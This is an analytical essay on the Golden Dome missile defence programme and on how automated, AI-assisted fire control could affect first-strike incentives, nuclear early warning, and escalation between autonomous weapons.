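The posture test is the easiest for a space-based defence to meet. Lamb, Grego and colleagues point out that a defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but rivals respond to it at once. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, expect those responses to be destabilising, and consider space-based interceptors expensive, brittle and easy to get around.

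### What Golden Dome is

President Donald Trump ordered the programme, originally called "Iron Dome for America", in January 2025. His order called for a design that included, at minimum, large numbers of space-based interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, told senators at the April hearing that it would protect the whole country against drones, cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles.

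Much of the design involves connecting existing systems. Guetlein described a command system that would act as a "glue layer" between them, with machines passing data directly to one another. The programme would automate this network and use AI to interpret more data to produce a better fire-control solution, meaning better information on where to aim. Pentagon slides from 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but Defense One reported that officials didn't explain what it would mean in practice.

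The Pentagon plans to build Golden Dome in two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, would mainly link existing weapons. It gives priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders. The second would add newer technology by 2035.

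In late 2026, the software was further along than the interceptors. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, had checked the command software and new links between sensors and weapons. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has published few details that would let outsiders judge that claim.

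Interceptors in orbit are still only planned. By August 2026, twelve companies had passed a first round of ground tests, in which they moved data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrated propulsion. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and the Pentagon would place large production contracts only if it then judged the idea feasible. Scoles (2026) reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the finished constellation could need thousands of interceptors.

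Money is the more immediate difficulty. Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in 2025, and DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes Holmes as saying that all the programme's funding was committed. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through a separate bill that may never pass. Senators who oversee defence spending instead proposed about $9.8 billion through the normal budget. Novelly's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) reports that Guetlein had warned in August there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the money a priority.

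Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty. The two figures are probably for different systems. CBO priced one that would fully carry out the president's order, and the Pentagon refused to brief it on the real design.

### The dispute over who decides

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence for research and engineering, made the strongest claim for delegation. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports her view that the command system must take decisions without human input because salvos of hypersonic weapons and massed missile attacks would leave people too little time.

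Porter's argument is persuasive for the boost phase but much less so for the rest of the flight. An intercontinental missile spends 20 to 30 minutes coasting through space, where telling warheads from decoys is a greater obstacle than lack of time. The argument also needs a further step, because even if people can't approve each shot, they can still choose the targets in advance, set the limits and decide when the system may fire by itself.

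Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a more specific scenario in March 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States only 90 seconds to respond. Michael said that a human operator might be unable to make out the target, and that letting a machine fire would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space.

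Pirate Wires (2026) published a longer version of Michael's argument. Finding and shooting the missile has to be automated because stationing people in space to do it would be impractical. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and choose a weapon.

Neither account explains where the 90 seconds come from, but the figure is close to what the physicists' timings leave for a typical solid-fuel missile once the defence knows where to aim. A 90-second limit doesn't by itself exclude people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and an order from a person on the ground can reach a satellite in low orbit in a fraction of a second. Whether there is time for a person depends on how much of the 90 seconds the interceptor needs for its flight. If it needs 60, a person could have up to 30, but if it needs 85, nobody could usefully take part.

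The claim of low risk is also open to doubt. There are fewer bystanders in space than in the air over Tehran, but a boost-phase defence might fire at a peaceful launch, and a successful shot might drop a live warhead on a third country. A hypersonic glide vehicle spends much of its flight inside the atmosphere, so an interception in space would have to come early, when there is the least evidence about its target.

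Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to SecurityWeek, it argued that even the best current models were too unreliable for such weapons. Michael said the company had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a laser defending a base against drones, but that the Pentagon couldn't ask for an exception for each new use. Pirate Wires reports that Anthropic called Michael's account of the missile discussion "patently false". The company also said it had never objected to particular military operations.

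The two sides disagree about what was said, and the public record can't settle that. Their disagreement about reliability is easier to narrow down, because Claude is a general-purpose model that works mainly with language, while missile defences use specialised software to classify radar returns and assign weapons. Evidence that a general-purpose model is unreliable therefore shows little about a radar classifier, which needs its own tests. Directive 3000.09 already waives senior review for local weapons such as a drone defence for a base, provided that an operator supervises them, so in that scenario the contract was more of an obstacle than the Pentagon's policy.

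Officials in charge of Golden Dome have sounded more cautious than Porter or Michael. Holmes told a conference in early 2026 that AI would sort large amounts of data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which describes a system with a human in the loop. Holmes also expected autonomy to reduce staffing. Guetlein said in September that the command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerated.

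Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and accept that people couldn't approve every shot in a large attack. But they object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. Somebody has to decide when the threat has accelerated, which engagements the machine may then take on, and what it should do about a track that might be a launch or debris. An adversary could also learn what moves the slider.

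Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval. This works because people wrote the rules in advance and have tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is useful but generous to automated interception, because a false interception could destroy a foreign rocket, while a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a while.

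Engineers could still test Golden Dome's software by letting it track peaceful satellite launches, with no interceptor connected, and counting how often it would have fired. After a hundred launches without a mistake, the real error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, the software would have to get about 3,000 launches right in a row, which would take thirty years at a hundred a year. Simulations can provide some of the missing evidence if the simulated launches resemble real ones closely enough.

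The slider between human approval and automatic fire causes a further problem in the boost phase. Commanders would have no time to move it after the first launch, so they would have to switch to automatic fire beforehand, on the basis of a warning. A surprise attack on the country's leaders, which the programme lists among its priorities to defend against, is designed to give no warning. The system would still be in its peacetime mode and would require approval from people who might be among the targets. Leaving orbital interceptors on automatic all the time would avoid this delay, but the software would then have to distinguish every peacetime satellite launch from an attack, with nobody able to stop a mistaken interception.

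## Faster defence and the incentive to strike first

A missile defence could make nuclear war more likely even if it never fired at a peaceful rocket, because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by a force damaged in a first strike. Faster software can make such a defence somewhat stronger. It can also give leaders in a crisis more or less time to think, depending on which decision it speeds up.

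### How a weak defence could reward a first strike

If a defence can absorb retaliation weakened by a first strike, both sides have a reason to strike first. The attacker can expect less damage in return than it would suffer without a defence. Its opponent can work this out too and comes under pressure to use its weapons before it loses them.

Deaile, in *Missile Defense Reimagined*, traces fears that defences could encourage a first strike to the Cold War strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling. Brodie worried that a side that thought it could stop retaliation might attack, and that its opponent might attack before the defence was finished. Schelling distrusted even civil defence, because a government that expected its people to survive retaliation might be more willing to start a war. In *Foreign Affairs*, Lieber and Press list missile shields among the ways Washington tried to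 escape mutual assured destruction. Pimpale, in the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, applies the argument to an attack planned with AI. Pimpale writes that even a well-executed strike would probably miss some submarines or mobile launchers, and that missile defence "is what makes the whole scheme viable".

Suppose a country has 100 interceptors and fires two at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. The country can engage 50 warheads, each with a 9 per cent chance of getting past both interceptors. If the opponent attacks with 500 warheads, 450 meet no interceptor and about 4.5 of the others get through, so about 455 arrive. But if the country strikes first and destroys 450 warheads, the opponent can retaliate with only 50, and about 4.5 arrive. The same interceptors stop about 9 per cent of the full attack and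 91 per cent of the retaliation.

Four or five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, and no sensible leader would prefer them to peace. The danger comes when a leader thinks war is coming anyway. Let q be the chance that the opponent will attack if left alone, A the number of warheads that would arrive in that attack, and R the number that would arrive in retaliation for a first strike. A leader who counted only the warheads landing at home would do better by striking first when

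q > R / A

Without a defence, the threshold is 50/500, or 10 per cent. With the defence, it is 4.5/455, or about 1 per cent, so a much weaker suspicion could be enough to favour striking first. The rule leaves out good reasons for restraint, including the millions of people the first strike would kill and the chance that it would fail. A leader who considers the loss of one city unacceptable wouldn't strike at either threshold, but the opponent can't be sure it faces such a leader.

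The argument also depends on the first strike destroying most of the opponent's warheads. If half of the opponent's 500 warheads survived, about 205 would arrive in retaliation despite the defence, and the threshold would fall only from 50 per cent to 45. A state with many missiles hidden at sea therefore has much less to fear from 100 interceptors than one whose missiles are in a few known places.

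### How much faster decisions would add

So far the defence has fired its interceptors in pairs. If faster decisions let it fire one interceptor, check the result and fire a second only after a miss, it uses 1.3 interceptors per warhead on average. The same 100 interceptors can then engage about 77 warheads instead of 50, and each warhead still has a 9 per cent chance of getting through.

| Incoming attack | Warheads that arrive if the defence fires pairs | Warheads that arrive if it fires again only after a miss |
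|---|---|---|
| 50 warheads | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 77 warheads | 31.5 | 7 |
| 100 warheads | 54.5 | 30 |
| 500 warheads | 455 | 430 |
| 50 warheads, each with nine perfect decoys | 45.5 | 43 |
| The same, with decoys partly sorted out | 27 | 15 |

A faster defence helps most when the retaliation is slightly too large for the slower defence to stop. Against 77 warheads, it prevents about 25 of the 31 explosions that the slower defence would allow. It also prevents about 25 explosions against 500 warheads, but that makes little difference to a retaliation of that size. Against 50 warheads, it only saves interceptors.

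Decoys eliminate most of the gain because the defence fires its extra shots at balloons. The last row assumes the classifier from the earlier example, which recognises 90 per cent of the warheads and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads. Better discrimination increases the benefit of faster decisions, and vice versa.

These figures make the defence look too effective if its aim is to stop every warhead. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, defines success as achieving a chosen probability that no warhead gets through. Firing two interceptors at each of 50 warheads would stop them all less than 1 per cent of the time. Against 20 warheads, the defence could fire five interceptors at each and stop them all about 95 per cent of the time. This second result is closer to the estimate in *How Much Ballistic Missile Defense Is Enough?*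 that 100 interceptors could stop 10 to 20 apparent warheads.

American claims have also assumed that several interceptors are fired at each target. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the homeland system's claimed success rate in the "high 90s" assumed four interceptors per target, and there would have been too few to fire four at each of eight missiles arriving at once. Even the 70 per cent in the example may be generous. Lamb and Grego (2025) point out in *Golden Dome* that no American system has yet shown it can intercept a single warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

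It is also doubtful that faster approval would make the second shot possible. Long-range warheads coast through space for 20 minutes or more, so saving ten seconds at a console seldom determines whether there is time for another shot. That depends mainly on how far the interceptor has to fly and how soon the sensors can confirm a hit.

Seconds matter far more in the boost phase. Stein and colleagues calculated how many orbital interceptors a defence would need if it took 15, 30 or 45 seconds after launch to detect a missile, assess it, decide to fire and release an interceptor. Against a hypothetical North Korean missile that burns for 100 seconds, a defence that took 45 seconds needed roughly twice as many interceptors as one that took 15. At 30 seconds, stopping even a handful of such missiles would take more than 5,000 interceptors of realistic speed. The 15-second case requires a highly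 automated command system and leaves "functionally no decision time". Automation therefore affects a rival's calculations mostly by making an orbital shield cheaper.

### Defences that make it safer to wait

Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, reached the opposite conclusion to Brodie and Schelling. As Deaile explains, Kahn wanted defences that would limit the damage if deterrence failed and make an attack harder to plan. An enemy that can't tell which of its warheads will get through can't be confident of disarming its victim. Kahn also thought that a country with some protection could make more believable threats on behalf of its allies.

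The first half of Kahn's case is strong when the defence protects missiles. In the earlier example, a state expects to lose 180 of its 200 warheads. Suppose each warhead sits on its own missile and the attacker fires one warhead at each missile. If interceptors around the bases stopped half of the attacking warheads, about 110 of the state's warheads would survive instead of 20, and its leader would have much less need to launch on an uncertain warning. Panda (2026) accepts part of this reasoning in *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*. Panda thinks a shield over the whole United States would make nuclear war more likely but considers defending selected zones less destabilising.

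Kahn's case is weaker when the defence covers cities, because the added credibility comes from being able to survive retaliation, which is what the other side fears. Automation blurs the distinction between defending cities and defending missile bases, because a networked battery that guards a base might also help defend a city.

Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that mutual vulnerability no longer works because any two of three large nuclear powers could together gain an advantage in a first strike on the third. The worry is reasonable, but it is at least as good a reason to build missiles that can survive an attack as to build a shield. A shield big enough for two opponents would also look to each of them twice as big as necessary.

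### What the Petrov incident shows about time

Faster identification could give leaders in a nuclear crisis more time to consider a warning. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, detection and reporting take eight, and a launch order has to go out five minutes before impact. The leader then has 17 minutes to decide. If software cut detection and reporting to three minutes, the leader would have 22, perhaps enough to wait for ground radars to confirm the attack. But the extra time helps only if leaders use it to check the warning. They could instead plan to launch sooner, and a rival could cancel the gain by deploying faster weapons.

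The false alarm of September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated five American missiles, supports both sides of the argument over faster detection. The warning came early enough for Stanislav Petrov to think about it, which is what fast detection should achieve, but more speed wouldn't have corrected the error. A faster classifier using the same satellite data would probably have made the same mistake sooner, possibly with a high confidence score. Software that compared the satellite data with an independent sensor could have exposed the error, but only once that sensor had relevant data.

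Petrov relied partly on his judgement that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A programmer could write software that treats any warning of fewer than ten missiles as a false alarm, but an enemy who learned of this rule could attack with nine.

A missile defence would have made waiting seem safer or more dangerous to Soviet leaders that night, depending on which side owned it. With the 100 interceptors of the example, the Soviet Union could have fired four at each of the five missiles, with about a 96 per cent chance of stopping them all, so its leaders could have risked waiting. If the United States had owned the interceptors, waiting would have looked more dangerous, because a larger attack behind the first five missiles might have left too few Soviet warheads to get through the American defence.

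### Horowitz on trust in machines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the fullest account of how AI might affect these pressures. Horowitz, who also co-authored the nine-country experiment on trust in AI, was a senior Pentagon official for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces and that one can argue logically for either side.

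Automating early warning is the most direct danger. No country has a large record of real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train warning software on simulated ones. Enemies might hack or deceive the software. Commanders who trusted it might employ fewer watch officers, leaving no one to question a false alarm as Petrov did, or the remaining officers might stop questioning it. Horowitz, however, doubts that armed forces would hand over the task, because they test critical systems strictly and leaders want to keep control of nuclear escalation. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. Tired or badly trained people also make mistakes that software could prevent.

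AI might also help an attacker find a country's retaliatory forces. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a successful strike. An attacker has to send a launcher's position to a weapon, and the launcher can drive away before the weapon arrives. Underwater drones are small, short of power and hard to communicate with. This dispute matters for missile defence because 100 interceptors threaten a country's ability to retaliate only if something else has already destroyed most of its retaliatory forces.

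A third danger is that governments put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which would have nobody aboard to make a judgement in a crisis. Russia has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though experts disagree about how close it is to deployment. But a country with few nuclear platforms might feel more secure if some of them could stay at sea or in the air for months. Most governments would also probably reject a system that weakened their control.

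The last danger is that AI could make conventional war so fast that leaders fear losing before they can deliberate. They may then adopt a launch-on-warning posture or authorise officers in advance to fire. Time pressure also pushes people towards snap judgements. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, but concedes that the problem is harder when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

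To decide between these arguments, Horowitz looks at how trust in a technology changes over time:

- At first people expect too much of it, and automation bias is at its worst. Horowitz counts the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example.
- After disappointments, the technology improves faster than its reputation. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were ready. In early warning, the same distrust could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly spotted a false alarm.
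- With experience, expectations come to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

Real cases may skip a stage or return to an earlier one after an accident. Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

Patriot's later history fits the sequence quite well. Firing was severely limited after the F/A-18 was lost, and crews are now trained to doubt the system more selectively. But Patriot crews had thousands of aircraft and some real missiles to learn from. Nuclear warning officers learn from false alarms and will hopefully never see an attack, so they may never find out whether they trust their systems too much or too little.

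Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. A country that expects it can retaliate gains little from a faster but unreliable system. North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting. Autocrats might too, because they distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer people involved in a launch.

The Soviet Union fits this prediction poorly because it had a huge arsenal and still built Perimetr to pass on launch authority if its leaders died. The prediction could still hold if Moscow trusted its missiles but doubted that its command would survive, which was the weakness Perimetr addressed. Horowitz similarly explains Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons by its sense of conventional inferiority. But a state can lack confidence in so many ways that almost any risky choice could be made to fit the prediction.

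If the prediction is right, missile defence can cause instability in a second way. An American shield that made a rival doubt its ability to retaliate would also give that rival more reason to automate its warning and launch systems, and that automation might be more dangerous than the shield.

### AI outside the nuclear forces

Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons wouldn't remove the risk of nuclear escalation, according to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire conventional or nuclear warheads. An AI-assisted cyberattack meant to blind a conventional defence could look like the start of a nuclear war.

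SIPRI focuses on two uses of AI. The first is software that advises commanders, which may describe a situation, predict events or recommend an action. It can predict where a ballistic missile will land because physics determines the answer, but it is much worse at inferring what an enemy intends. SIPRI cites a 2024 experiment in which language models often chose more escalatory options than people did in fictional crises. Those models are now old, and fictional crises are weak evidence of how models would advise commanders in real ones, but it is still difficult to infer intentions from behaviour.

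The second use is autonomy in conventional weapons and sensors that could find and destroy nuclear forces. SIPRI expects this use to worsen the destabilising effects of other technologies, including missile defence. Like Horowitz, SIPRI thinks the large and varied arsenals of advanced states will probably survive such attacks in the near term. It considers smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more vulnerable.

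The two analyses differ mainly over the source of the danger. Horowitz concentrates on whether governments will choose to put unreliable AI into nuclear systems, and gives them some credit for caution. In SIPRI's account, even a cautious government can receive a distorted picture from its conventional forces while officials remain formally in charge. The consequences depend on launch posture. Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, so a decision based on bad advice could quickly become irreversible. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and software can't remove the time needed to put them together.

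### How Russia, China and North Korea have responded

Russia and China both object to Golden Dome. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* quotes Moscow calling it "very destabilizing" and Beijing warning that it would turn "space into a war zone". Lamb and Grego (2026) recount in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that President Vladimir Putin had already presented new delivery systems in 2018 as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

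Several Russian weapons suit that purpose. Putin has suggested that the Sarmat, a heavy missile that Russia tested successfully in May 2026, could reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding much of the American warning and defence network. In 2017 Russia tested a design that gives each warhead its own small rocket stage, so that one interception late in the missile's flight can't destroy them all. It has also deployed a laser, Peresvet, to dazzle satellites that might watch its mobile missiles. Stein and colleagues think Russia could use the laser against orbital interceptors or the satellites that guide them.

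China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, according to CSIS, and in 2021 it tested a system that can deliver a warhead from orbit. It has also tested anti-satellite missiles. Chinese diplomats and military specialists reportedly called their planned response to a space-based shield the "Andropov solution", after the Soviet idea of answering such a shield with cheap countermeasures instead of building one. At its party congress in February 2026, North Korea set a goal of developing "special assets" for attacking satellites. Such weapons would threaten spy satellites as well as orbital interceptors, so the announcement doesn't prove that North Korea is reacting to missile defence.

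CSIS argues that Russia and China would build much of this with or without Golden Dome. The Soviet Union was working on space weapons in the 1960s, and neither government now shows much interest in a stable balance. CSIS accepts that the two may develop ways around the shield but regards this as normal military competition, like the search for defences against stealth aircraft. The dates support part of this argument, since the Russian announcement, the Chinese orbital test and most of the build-up came before January 2025, too early for Golden Dome to have caused them.

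Earlier American defences could have contributed to Russian and Chinese weapons programmes. Putin has said they did in Russia's case, though he also had reasons to present new weapons as defensive. China's motives are harder to separate, but SIPRI thinks they probably include concern about advanced American conventional weapons. Lamb and Grego are concerned with how rivals will respond to a programme with Golden Dome's budget and ambitions. Russia could respond quickly by loading more warheads onto existing missiles, since the New START limits lapsed in February 2026. In *We Might Regret Golden Dome’s Greatest Ambition*, Facini and Stewart (2025) saw two displays of Russian weapons in autumn 2025 as a preview of how rivals could respond.

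All these responses are to interceptors or the sensors that guide them. There is much less evidence of a response to automation itself, and it mostly concerns attack. In 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to mention drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, and Ukraine has used drones with AI against Russian bomber bases and a strategic warning radar. SIPRI also notes that the American conventional weapons that worry China are likely to become more autonomous. Neither example shows a government changing its nuclear forces because automation had made another country's missile defence faster.

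Stein and colleagues suggest that China could exploit a highly automated shield by regularly launching cheap research rockets whose exhaust resembles that of a nuclear missile, so that the shield wasted interceptors on them. An attacker can also shorten the time its missiles burn. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a 100-second burn would make a solid-fuel missile only about 5 per cent heavier. A shorter burn would leave the defence less time to decide and push it towards more automation, which the attacker could then exploit with research rockets.

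Rivals can't see how quickly the software decides, so a cautious planner would probably assume it works well. If so, announcing that a defence system is "AI-enabled" might worry a rival before the system has improved, while a real improvement made in secret might cause no reaction.

### India and Pakistan

In South Asia, flight times are shorter and arsenals are smaller. A ballistic missile that travels 600 km spends about six minutes in flight on the simplest calculation, compared with half an hour for an intercontinental one. Identifying a missile 20 seconds sooner would save about 6 per cent of the shorter flight time, but only 1 per cent of the longer one. Faster software could therefore be more useful there, both to a defence and to a leader trying to establish whether a warning is real. But people would also have far less time to notice an error.

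According to SIPRI, being neighbours shortens warning time and so adds pressure to retaliate at once, but radioactive fallout might also drift back across the border and discourage any nuclear use. India's policy of no first use and its peacetime practice of storing warheads separately from missiles should slow a launch down. That protection would weaken if India fitted warheads to missiles during a crisis, when false warnings would be most dangerous.

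Missile defence weakens retaliation more for small arsenals. If 40 warheads survived a first strike, the 100 interceptors of the earlier example would let through between three and four. If 1,000 survived, as they might from a much larger arsenal, about 955 would get through. A defence that Russia could ignore might therefore alarm Pakistan if India built it, and Pakistan is one of the countries that Horowitz expects to find automation tempting. Pakistan could also add warheads or disperse its launchers, which would restore some of its confidence without automating any part of the decision to fire.

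## Whether only autonomous systems could respond to one another

Indian and Pakistani leaders would have only minutes to judge a warning of attack. Some strategists expect competition in speed to go much further, until people have no useful part in the fighting and each side's machines respond directly to the other's. A war could then start or spread before anyone had decided that it should. Writers on the subject call this a flash war. The argument for expecting one has five steps:

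1. In a fight between similar weapons, the side that decides faster wins.
2. Waiting for a person's approval costs enough time to lose.
3. At least one rival will let its machines fire without that approval.
4. Other states then have to do the same or accept defeat.
5. Once both sides have delegated, their machines react to each other faster than people can follow or stop them.

In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would delegate authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he said it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer (2017), who quote these remarks in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, report that Work expected the race for speed to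 lead inexorably to delegation. The words they quote are more tentative, and Work added that the Pentagon hadn't fully figured the problem out.

Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two swarms of armed drones face each other at close range. The control software would have a split second to react to signs of an attack, either by evading or by firing before the drones were destroyed. A malfunction, a sudden manoeuvre or sunlight that looked like a rocket flame could start the shooting. Neither side could test the encounter beforehand, and nobody could work out every possible outcome.

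*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) connects fighting in which only autonomous systems could respond to one another with a familiar fear that a state could lose a war before its leaders had time to deliberate. That fear could lead to early nuclear use. The paper also notes that reacting at machine speed could help a state that does it alone but leave both sides worse off if both do it.

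Some Chinese military writers expect a battlefield "singularity", after which the human mind can't keep up with combat. Kania (2017) explains in *Battlefield Singularity* that commanders would still have ultimate authority but wouldn't take part in each decision, and that people would remain the planners and administrators. This change is usually described as moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

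### Racing the missile or racing the opponent

The claim that the faster side wins fits a duel better than missile defence, in which a ship's crew races the incoming missile. Automating the enemy's own ship defences doesn't make its missiles arrive sooner, so a navy's direct reason to speed up its interceptors is the number and speed of the enemy's missiles, not the speed of the enemy's interceptors. Machines already respond to machines in the sense that Phalanx, the ships' automatic gun, fires at incoming missiles.

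*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) gives Phalanx as a case where waiting for a crew member's approval could be fatal to the ship. This is a good argument for an automatic mode on a ship's last line of defence, but it doesn't show that the same holds for weapons that fire at other launchers from much farther away.

In a duel, the outcome depends on how long the weapons take to arrive. Suppose two launchers detect each other at the same moment. One fires after a machine's decision time m and the other after a person's decision time h, and each side's missile takes a time F to reach the other. The slower side loses its launcher before it can fire only if

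h > m + F

Suppose the machine takes one second to fire and the person takes 15. If the launchers are 100 km apart and their missiles fly at 1 km/s, the flight takes 100 seconds, so the slower side fires 86 seconds before the enemy's missile arrives and can hit back even though it may still lose its launcher. If the launchers are only 2 km apart, the flight takes two seconds, and the faster side destroys its opponent's launcher 12 seconds before the person would have fired.

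The delay from human approval can therefore be decisive at close range but matters little at long range. This supports Altmann and Sauer's choice of neighbouring swarms as the dangerous case. It also fits Work's exceptions, jamming and attacks on computer networks, which reach their targets almost instantly. Two fleets a hundred kilometres apart have much less reason to remove people from the decision to fire at each other, even if both need automatic guns against incoming missiles.

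### Whether rivals would delegate, and others follow

China is the rival American officials usually have in mind, and the evidence about it is mixed. Kania found that officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, openly discussed taking people out of the loop. But the army tends to keep authority at high levels. Some commanders use modern communications to bypass intermediate officers and direct small units themselves, a practice known as "skip-echelon command". Commanders who distrust their subordinates might welcome machines that replace them, or might be just as unwilling to give up control to software. Kania thought an early move to full autonomy was unlikely.

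Four years later, CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study of articles by Chinese writers, still described a debate. CNA expected the Chinese military to adopt AI and autonomy anyway while it worked out how to use them. Published articles are a better guide to what officers are thinking about than to how their weapons operate, so neither study can establish whether China would let machines fire first.

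Governments can't see which mode a rival's weapons are in, so they may fear that it has delegated decisions to machines. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference could be a single checkbox on a screen. A government that assumes the worst might then delegate in response to a rival that hadn't. But because the setting is so easy to change, governments have less reason to use it in peacetime, and each can build the option and leave it off. The danger then lies in a crisis, when both sides might switch it on within hours of each other.

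Altmann and Sauer disagree with Leys about how many states could follow with autonomous weapons of their own. Altmann and Sauer expect the weapons to spread easily, because autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, and because the sensors are on sale for civilian uses such as self-driving cars. They count ten countries with armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. Leys replies that weapons good enough to matter against the United States will be complex, so for some time only the most advanced militaries are likely to have them. Leys may be right about the weapons needed to win a war, but a crude weapon that fires at false signs of attack could be more likely than a sophisticated one to start a war by accident.

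States need to match a rival's automation only if the extra speed helps them more than the resulting accidents harm them. Where flight times are long, the gain is small. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasises that governments also value control for its own sake. They can automate their defences without letting machines choose targets on enemy territory. States do face pressure to match rivals in electronic warfare and in close combat between drones, but that pressure doesn't necessarily extend to other military activities.

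### Interception and return fire

Intercepting a missile destroys a weapon the enemy has already used, whereas firing back at the launcher destroys something the enemy still has and so gives the enemy a new attack to answer. Altmann and Sauer note that some weapons sold as defensive already target the source of incoming fire by themselves.

A thought experiment shows how much this difference matters. Its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration rather than a forecast. Suppose that each shot provokes g shots in reply on average, and that each round of replies takes ten seconds. If a single shot starts the exchange, the average number of shots in round n is

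gⁿ

The exchange dies out when g is below 1 and grows when g is above 1. At g = 1.2, the two sides are firing about six times as fast after 100 seconds as at the start.

| Replies to each shot (g) | Shots per round after 100 seconds | Total shots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 171 |

Delegating replies to machines shortens each round, but it doesn't by itself raise g. At g = 1.2 and ten seconds a round, the rate of fire doubles every 38 seconds. If people approved each reply and a round took five minutes, the rate would double every 19 minutes. The exchange would still grow, but leaders would have time to call each other or order a halt.

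Machines might even lower g. According to Altmann and Sauer, supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine without fear or an instinct for self-preservation could hold its fire longer than a soldier. A commander can risk losing a cheap drone while waiting to see what happens next. But this restraint depends on the commander wanting the machine to wait. In the swarm example, the side that holds its fire might lose its whole swarm, so its programmers would have a strong reason to make the swarm shoot early.

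For pure interception, g is close to zero because an interceptor that hits a missile gives the enemy nothing new to shoot back at. The exception is an interceptor that the enemy mistakes for an attack. When a rocket rises from a battery near the border, the enemy's radar may not show at first whether the rocket is heading for a missile or a city.

Suppose each attacking shot draws a shots of return fire and b interceptors, and each interceptor provokes c further attacking shots because the enemy misreads it. The exchange then grows if

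a + bc > 1

If a defence fires two interceptors at each missile, and the enemy mistakes one interceptor in fifty for an attack and fires five shots in reply, then b is 2, c is 0.1, and misreading adds their product, 0.2, to the total. If neither side uses return fire, the exchange soon stops. If return fire already contributes 0.9, misreading raises the total to 1.1, which is above 1, so the exchange grows. Misread interceptors are therefore most dangerous between forces that already shoot back automatically.

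Armed drones make such mistakes more likely, since the same aircraft might be there to intercept missiles or to attack. Altmann and Sauer mention that an American proposal to use stealthy drones for missile defence reportedly alarmed Russia. A drone that waits near a launch site for a missile to take off could presumably attack the site as well.

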